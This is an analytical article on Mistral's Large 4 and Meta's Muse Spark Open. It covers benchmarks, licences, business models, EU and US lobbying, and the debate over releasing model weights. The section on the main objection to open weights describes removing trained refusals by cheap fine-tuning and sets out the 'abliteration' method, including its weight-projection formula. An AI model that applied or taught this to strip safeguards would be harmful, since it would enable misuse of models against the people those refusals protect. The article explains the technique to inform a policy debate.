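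The preview's score comes from Downing's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (2026). The other mid-October scores come from 智东西's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* ("America's strongest open model has just been released! Would it rank only seventh in China?", 2026). The later scores come from *Mistral Large 4* (2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick.

The harder tests explain most or all of the 12 points that Large 4 lost over three weeks of further training, since GLM-5.3 lost 13 without any new version. Large 4 trailed GLM-5.3 by seven points before the tests changed and by six afterward. The extra training may have improved Large 4 a good deal at some tasks, but it did little for its overall position.

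Large 4 does better in Mistral's own charts. The final version solved 41 per cent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model can use a computer's command line. The preview solved 28 per cent, GLM-5.3 40 per cent and Muse Spark Open 6 per cent. Large 4 also led the open-weight models on FrontierCode 2.0, a private coding test, with 19.7 per cent, although KIberblick adds that Claude Opus 5.5 reaches 46 per cent. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Large 4 to GLM-5.3 on 64 per cent of prompts and to Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 per cent.

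Other figures from Mistral are less consistent with rapid improvement. Mistral announced the preview with a score of 49.8 per cent on a coding index that averages three tests, including Terminal-Bench. The final version scored 48 per cent, even though its Terminal-Bench result had risen by 13 points. If the index still averages the same three tests, the average of the other two must have fallen from about 61 to about 52 per cent. Artificial Analysis had tested the preview privately, before its public set-up was ready, so a change in the set-up could explain the drop. Mistral also claims to lead open-weight models in defensive security, but its chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows DeepSeek and Xiaomi ahead.

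Meta's published results were mixed too. Muse Spark Open led the models in Meta's table on two tests of office work and tool use, but trailed Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and GLM-5.3 on command-line coding and long software projects. The available evidence favors Large 4 over Muse Spark Open for coding. Determining which is better overall would require scores for both final models on the same version of the index.

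### The ranking in December 2026

Neither company's claim to a first place lasted long. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, six days after Mistral's release, and KIberblick reports that it scored 67 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, then replaced Muse Spark Open as the leading American open-weight model.

Raschka's ranking for 3 December puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open models, with 337 points on the long-run index, and Ergo at 323. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, has 368. Closed models had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier and Ergo's 177 days earlier. The real gaps are probably larger because, as Raschka points out, laboratories may reach such scores privately long before they release anything.

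Better scores do not always win more users. Lambert finds that developers adopt Western open-weight models far more than Chinese ones of similar size and performance, even when the Chinese models come out first. That should help both Meta and Mistral, but the effect is hard to measure because neither company can see who runs its weights on private machines. Meta announced a billion Llama downloads in March 2025, but download counts include repeat downloads by the same servers.

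### What the licences allow

| Licence | Used for | Commercial use | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Large 3 | Free | Keep the licence and notices |
| Mistral Research License | Large 2 | Only with a separate agreement | Research and non-commercial use are free |
| Mistral Non-Production License | Codestral, a coding model of May 2024 | Only with a separate agreement | Testing and development are free |
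| Llama licence | Llama 2 to Llama 4 | Free below 700 million monthly users | Use policy; "Built with Llama" label since 2024; excludes EU companies from the multimodal Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models |
| Muse licence | Muse Spark Open | Free below $20 million in monthly revenue | Use policy; "Built with Muse" label; also covers outputs and derived models |
| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Large 4 | Free, except for companies that sell access to models | Keep the licence notice |

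The thresholds affect very different companies. Llama's was 700 million users in the month before each model's release, which only a few companies, such as Google, ever exceeded. The Muse threshold is $20 million in monthly revenue across a company's entire business, so it covers any large manufacturer or bank. Lambert writes that such a company may use Muse Spark Open internally but needs a separate agreement to build it into a product. He expects many to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant cases. No court has tested the licence.

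By contrast, Mistral's terms for Large 4 depend on how a company uses the model rather than on its size. A bank of any size can build the model into its software for free, but even a tiny hosting company has to ask Mistral for a licence. The restriction applies when customers have "meaningful control over the inputs", but KIberblick found that the licence does not say when a product with a free-form chat window gives customers that much control.

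Meta has attracted the most criticism for its use of the word "open". The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected in July 2023 that the Llama 2 licence discriminated between users and purposes. Meta kept calling Llama open source. When the OSI published a definition for AI in October 2024, Meta replied that no single definition could fit such complex systems. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta used "open-weight" throughout instead of "open source". Lambert still objects to the licence because unusual terms give developers a reason to choose a competitor.

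Mistral's critics complained instead that it called Large 4 open-weight before publishing the weights or the licence. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), from a French site that checks AI companies' promises, counted six uses of "open-weight" in the preview announcement, when Mistral's documentation still listed both as "Coming soon". Mistral released the weights by its deadline, but the licence was stricter than the Apache 2.0 terms of Large 3. It also fails the OSI's definition of open-source software because it treats hosting companies differently from everyone else.

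Even an Apache 2.0 license does not make a model open source under the OSI's AI definition, which also requires detailed information about the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none met this requirement.

### Two ways to pay for a model

Advertising brought in about $160 billion of Meta's $164.5 billion revenue in 2024. In his essay that year, Zuckerberg argued that Meta could afford to give Llama away because it did not sell access to models. Free models could also save Meta money if outside developers improved them and made them cheaper to run.

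Mistral has no such income. It sells access to its models, software for building on them, computing capacity, and help with adapting models to a customer's data. On its website, Mistral now advertises "sovereign AI", meaning systems that customers control and that no foreign supplier can switch off. It lists AXA, HSBC, BMW and the European Space Agency among its customers. For these customers, downloadable weights are part of the product. The licence for Large 4 protects that business, because a hosting company that offered the same model more cheaply would take Mistral's sales without paying for the training.

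Meta's old argument is weaker now that it sells access too. Its small closed model, Muse Ember, is available only through Meta's own services. It scored 36 on the Intelligence Index at a cost of $0.14 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026). KIberblick's figures for Mistral Large 4 are 26 points and $2.06 per task. The two scores are from different weeks, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score changed by only one point between them, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Mistral can hardly compete on price, but it can still sell to a bank or ministry that has to keep its data on its own servers, where Muse Ember does not run.

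## What the two companies argued for in Brussels and Washington

Since 2023, Mistral and Meta have made much the same argument to governments, that the law should regulate what people do with AI and leave developers free to publish weights. They have rarely made it together, and only two of the eight texts below are signed by both companies in their own names.

| Date | Text | Mistral | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
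| June 2023 | Executives' letter against the draft AI Act | The three founders | Yann LeCun |
| October 2023 | Statement on AI safety and openness | Mensch, Cédric O, Charles Gorintin | LeCun, Joelle Pineau |
| November 2023 | Letter to President Biden | Mensch | LeCun |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Company | Company |
| July 2025 | Letter asking for a pause in the AI Act | Mensch | No |
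| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Company | Refused |
| July 2026 | Letter on open weights | Company | Company |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Company | No |

### Three letters in 2023

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its draft of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, with rules for "foundation models", large models that developers adapt to many uses. Two weeks later, more than 150 executives and researchers objected in an open letter, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023). They expected the compliance costs and liability risks to drive companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to set only general principles and leave the details to an expert regulator, and they did not mention open models.

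Mensch, Lample and Lacroix signed for Mistral, which was about two months old. The rest of the founding team signed under other titles, Samuelian-Werve and Gorintin as executives of Alan and O as a former minister. Jeannette zu Fürstenberg, whose fund La Famiglia had just invested in Mistral, also signed. The list did not show that these last four had an interest in Mistral.

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave his affiliation as "Meta, NYU". He was the only signatory from Meta, and the company did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Lincoln Daily News. The letter is therefore evidence of LeCun's view, not Meta's.

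Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published that October, was entirely about openness. Its signatories accepted that people can abuse open models, but argued that the same is true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. This time O and Gorintin signed as members of Mistral. Two of Meta's most senior researchers, LeCun and FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, also signed.

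The letter to Biden came from the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz in November. Biden had just ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, thought that such reporting would make development harder and more expensive and could hurt open-source projects. Mensch and LeCun both signed the letter, Press Herald reported. Andreessen Horowitz had ties to both companies. It led Mistral's next financing round a month later, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. The letter also claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the inability to fully explain how a model reaches its answers. Casado and another signatory, the programmer John Carmack, later admitted that this was false.

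### How open models got lighter duties in the AI Act

Parliament's draft would have required the developer of any foundation model to reduce foreseeable risks, test the model, document it and register it in an EU database. The draft exempted much open-source software from the Act, but not open-source foundation models.

Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states. On 10 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules for foundation models. About a week later, they proposed in a joint paper that developers publish "model cards" describing what a model can do and where it fails, and follow a code of conduct, at first without penalties. The three governments argued that the risk lies in how people use a model, not in the model itself. Mensch made the same argument in public that month, comparing the Act to product-safety law, and LeCun wrote that regulating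 foundation models amounted to regulating research.

It is hard to say how much of this was Mistral's doing. France wanted a national champion anyway, and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha. But Mistral had unusual access to the French government. O had followed the AI Act as a minister and now held shares in the company. In September 2023 the government appointed O, Mensch and LeCun to a fifteen-member committee to advise it on generative AI. Seven of the members had signed the June letter.

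The negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose AI model, the term that replaced "foundation model", to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source. This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

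In February 2024, a few weeks after EU governments approved this text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a closed flagship model. Several members of Parliament felt tricked, because Mistral's supporters had defended lighter rules as a way to protect a European challenger from American companies.

The exemption may be little use to either company's largest models today. Ortiz (2026), in *Why Mistral's 1T model is a hedge against lock-in*, reports that Mistral used 4,000 Grace Blackwell processors for Large 4. Each processor can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. If Mistral got 40 per cent of that speed, and training took about two months, as Franzen reported, the total is

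$$4{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 5.2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2 \times 10^{25}.$$

Even at half that efficiency, Large 4 would be at about the limit. The licences are a second obstacle. The European Commission's guidelines do not count a licence as open source if it restricts commercial use or excludes large users, and the licences for Large 4 and Muse Spark Open both have such restrictions. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, suggests that the release fits the Act's exemption. This is doubtful for Muse Spark Open but true of Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that Meta released in August under Apache 2.0.

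### Lobbying in Washington

Meta was much more active than Mistral in the United States. In December 2023, it founded the AI Alliance with IBM to promote open AI. Mistral was not a founding member. IBM's head of government affairs told Fortune (2023) that warnings about open-source AI were a "classic regulatory capture approach", meaning that established companies were using regulation to keep out competitors.

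Biden's order also called for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, invited public comments in early 2024. The risks it listed included the falling cost of retraining a model for harmful purposes and the difficulty of monitoring models that anyone can run. In July, NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions for now, as Fortune (2024) reported, but that the government should keep watching and be ready to act. The result suited Meta, since Mark Zuckerberg had lobbied for a more open approach.

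California came closer to a binding rule with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and let the state sue those that did not. Meta opposed the bill, arguing that it would deter open releases by making developers responsible for what other people did with their models. Mistral does not seem to have taken a public position, though Andreessen Horowitz, by then one of its main investors, campaigned hard against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

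In 2025 Meta was among the companies lobbying Congress to bar states for ten years from regulating AI. The Senate rejected the idea 99 to 1. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged open weights as a way to spread American technology.

A year later, that support looked less secure. The US government accused the Chinese company Moonshot of training its open-weight model, Kimi K3, on the answers of an Anthropic model, a practice called "distilling". Moonshot denied it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he supported open-source AI, but not as "open season on American IP", according to TechRadar. Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which both companies signed, appeared days later. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) says Microsoft coordinated the letter and interprets it as an attempt to prevent federal limits on open weights.

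The signatories asked for computing power and shared training data for researchers, no "premature restrictions" on open models, and no broad rules against distillation. The first version had 25 signatories. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). A company's signature is weak evidence of its intentions, since Google and OpenAI mostly sell closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed.

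### The split over the EU's code of practice

On 3 July 2025, Mensch and more than 40 other European executives asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They complained of overlapping rules and missing technical standards. A week later, the Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Mistral immediately agreed to sign it.

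Meta refused to sign the code on 18 July. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He supported his argument by citing the letter Mensch had signed, which asked for a pause.

Mistral wanted the duties to start later, but if they were going to start in August, signing the code was the simplest way to comply. The Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Mistral also sells to European banks and ministries, and a refusal would have been awkward to explain to them. Meta had less to lose with such customers and a long history of disputes with EU regulators. In 2024 Zuckerberg had signed another letter, described by Out-Law News, against "inconsistent regulatory decision making" about European training data. The issue mattered especially to Meta because it wanted to train on its users' public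 posts.

Meta refused the code but must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way. Kitson notes that the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned. But that November, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay would help many of the companies that had asked for a pause, but it left Mistral's main duties as a model developer in place.

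The two companies differed again over the Paris Call, a declaration on AI safety that President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies, while Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine of each. Both lists include Mistral but not Meta.

Mistral gave up little by signing. Developers promised to be able to shut down models "within their control", which leaves out every copy that someone else has downloaded. They agreed to support outside testing only "where appropriate". They acknowledged the risk that people remove safeguards from open-weight models and the importance of addressing it, but did not commit to any particular measure.

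### The case for open weights, and the main objection

Meta and Mistral have made three main arguments, all of which appear in the 2026 letter. The first is that outsiders can examine an open-weight model and find flaws that its developer missed. The second is that more companies can compete because they do not have to train a model from scratch. The third is that customers keep control of a model they hold on their own servers, because nobody can withdraw it. Lample applied this point to cybersecurity in his interview with Ortiz, saying that a company cannot risk depending on a defensive model that "might disappear one day".

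The main objection to releasing model weights is that a developer cannot take them back, and anyone who has them can remove the model's safeguards. Fortune (2023) called this the "fundamental problem" with Meta's approach. The safeguards inside a model are mostly refusals trained into it late in its development, and further training can undo them. Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had undone them in the chat version of Llama 2 13B for less than $200, without much loss of ability.

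An even cheaper method, "abliteration", needs no training. Andy Arditi and colleagues described the idea in 2024 after testing 13 open chat models. They ran harmful and harmless requests through each model, recorded the numbers inside it, and took the difference between the two averages. This gave a direction $r$, scaled to length 1, that is strongly active when the model is about to refuse. They then changed each table of weights $W$ that could write to this direction:

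$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

The new table cannot produce output along $r$, so the model mostly stops refusing, while its other abilities stay nearly intact. The Paris Call mentions this technique by name.

The 2026 letter conceded that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified copies are hard to trace, but argued that closed models can also leak or fail and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. This is a reasonable argument against a total ban, but it doesn't show that every model is safe to release. Equal access helps defenders only if they can fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them.

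The signatories' comparison with open-source software is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find and correct flaws. Even if the developer released a safer version, users who want a harmful model would not install it. The letter also asks for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That works for products that a company can recall, but an open-weights release would already be permanent by the time harm was proven.

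A better defence rests on marginal risk, the extra harm that a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. Large 4 and Muse Spark Open scored below several Chinese open-weight models when they came out. If the Chinese models can already help an attacker as much, another release adds little danger. But this defence does not cover a company that releases an open model more capable than any before it.

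### What the companies did in October 2026

Meta's decisions that month were more consistent with the objection than with the letter. It kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed and published a weaker one, Muse Spark Open. Meta wrote that open weights carry "their own considerations", and that it had therefore given Muse Spark Open additional safety training. It also said the model met the thresholds in its safety framework, and promised a full evaluation report later. A threshold is the more important safeguard here because it applies before release, when the company can still withhold the model.

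Wang gave both safety and capability as reasons, so it is impossible to tell how much of the decision was commercial. Zuckerberg had suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Kitson contrasts this with Muse Wonder, for which Meta had published no performance data.

Mistral did release its flagship, which is more consistent with what both companies had told Washington. It also paid more attention to safeguards than before. In 2023 it released the chat version of Mistral 7B with a notice that the model had no moderation mechanism. For Large 4, it advertised an average refusal rate of 96.6 per cent on the malicious cyber prompts in three tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. By Mistral's own measurements, the rate was 94 per cent for Kimi K3, 87 per cent for GLM-5.3 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

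These numbers are useful to a company that wants to offer Large 4 to its staff or customers without changing it. Even then, about one malicious request in 29 got through, and a determined attacker can rephrase a request many times. The rate is almost irrelevant to someone who downloads the weights to misuse them, because the same model might refuse nothing after abliteration.

The risk in that case depends on how much the model can do once its safeguards are removed. Mistral promotes Large 4's ability to find and reproduce vulnerabilities in code, which is useful to both defenders and attackers. A more informative test would remove the refusals first, record the resources that took, and then measure how much the model helps with an attack. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data would be harder to reverse than a refusal, though it can also make the model worse at defence.

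In Seoul, both companies had promised to set risk limits in advance and to hold back any model they could not keep within those limits. They were due to publish their frameworks by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Meta published its framework that month, but Mistral had not published one by then.

### Independence from whom?

Mistral's interests differ most from Meta's when the customer is a European government. In *European AI: A playbook to own it*, a policy paper for the EU, Mistral asks that public buyers in strategic sectors prefer "European-controlled" companies. To qualify, a company would need to have its seat and substantial operations in the EU and be free of decisive control from outside it. EU institutions would have to justify buying AI from anywhere else. These rules would exclude Meta but let Mistral keep its American investors, as long as none of them controlled it.

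The test depends on who owns the supplier, not on whether its weights are open. This is hard to reconcile with the July 2026 letter, whose signatories argued that customers gain control by holding the weights themselves. If they are right, a French ministry could run Muse Spark Open on its own servers and have little to fear from Meta or Washington. Mistral can answer that the ministry would still depend on Meta for the next version, support and licence terms. Meta's exclusion of EU companies from Llama 4 is a good example. But by giving this answer, Mistral would also concede that open weights provide less independence than the signatories claimed.

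It was odd for Mistral to sign the letter, because its stated aim was to "extend American technological leadership", while Mensch warns in the playbook that Europe has become too reliant on "foreign dominance". Mistral presumably signed because American restrictions on open weights would hurt it too. Meta has no such conflict. Kitson reports that Wang expects open models to dominate the industry and wants the centre of their development to stay in the United States.
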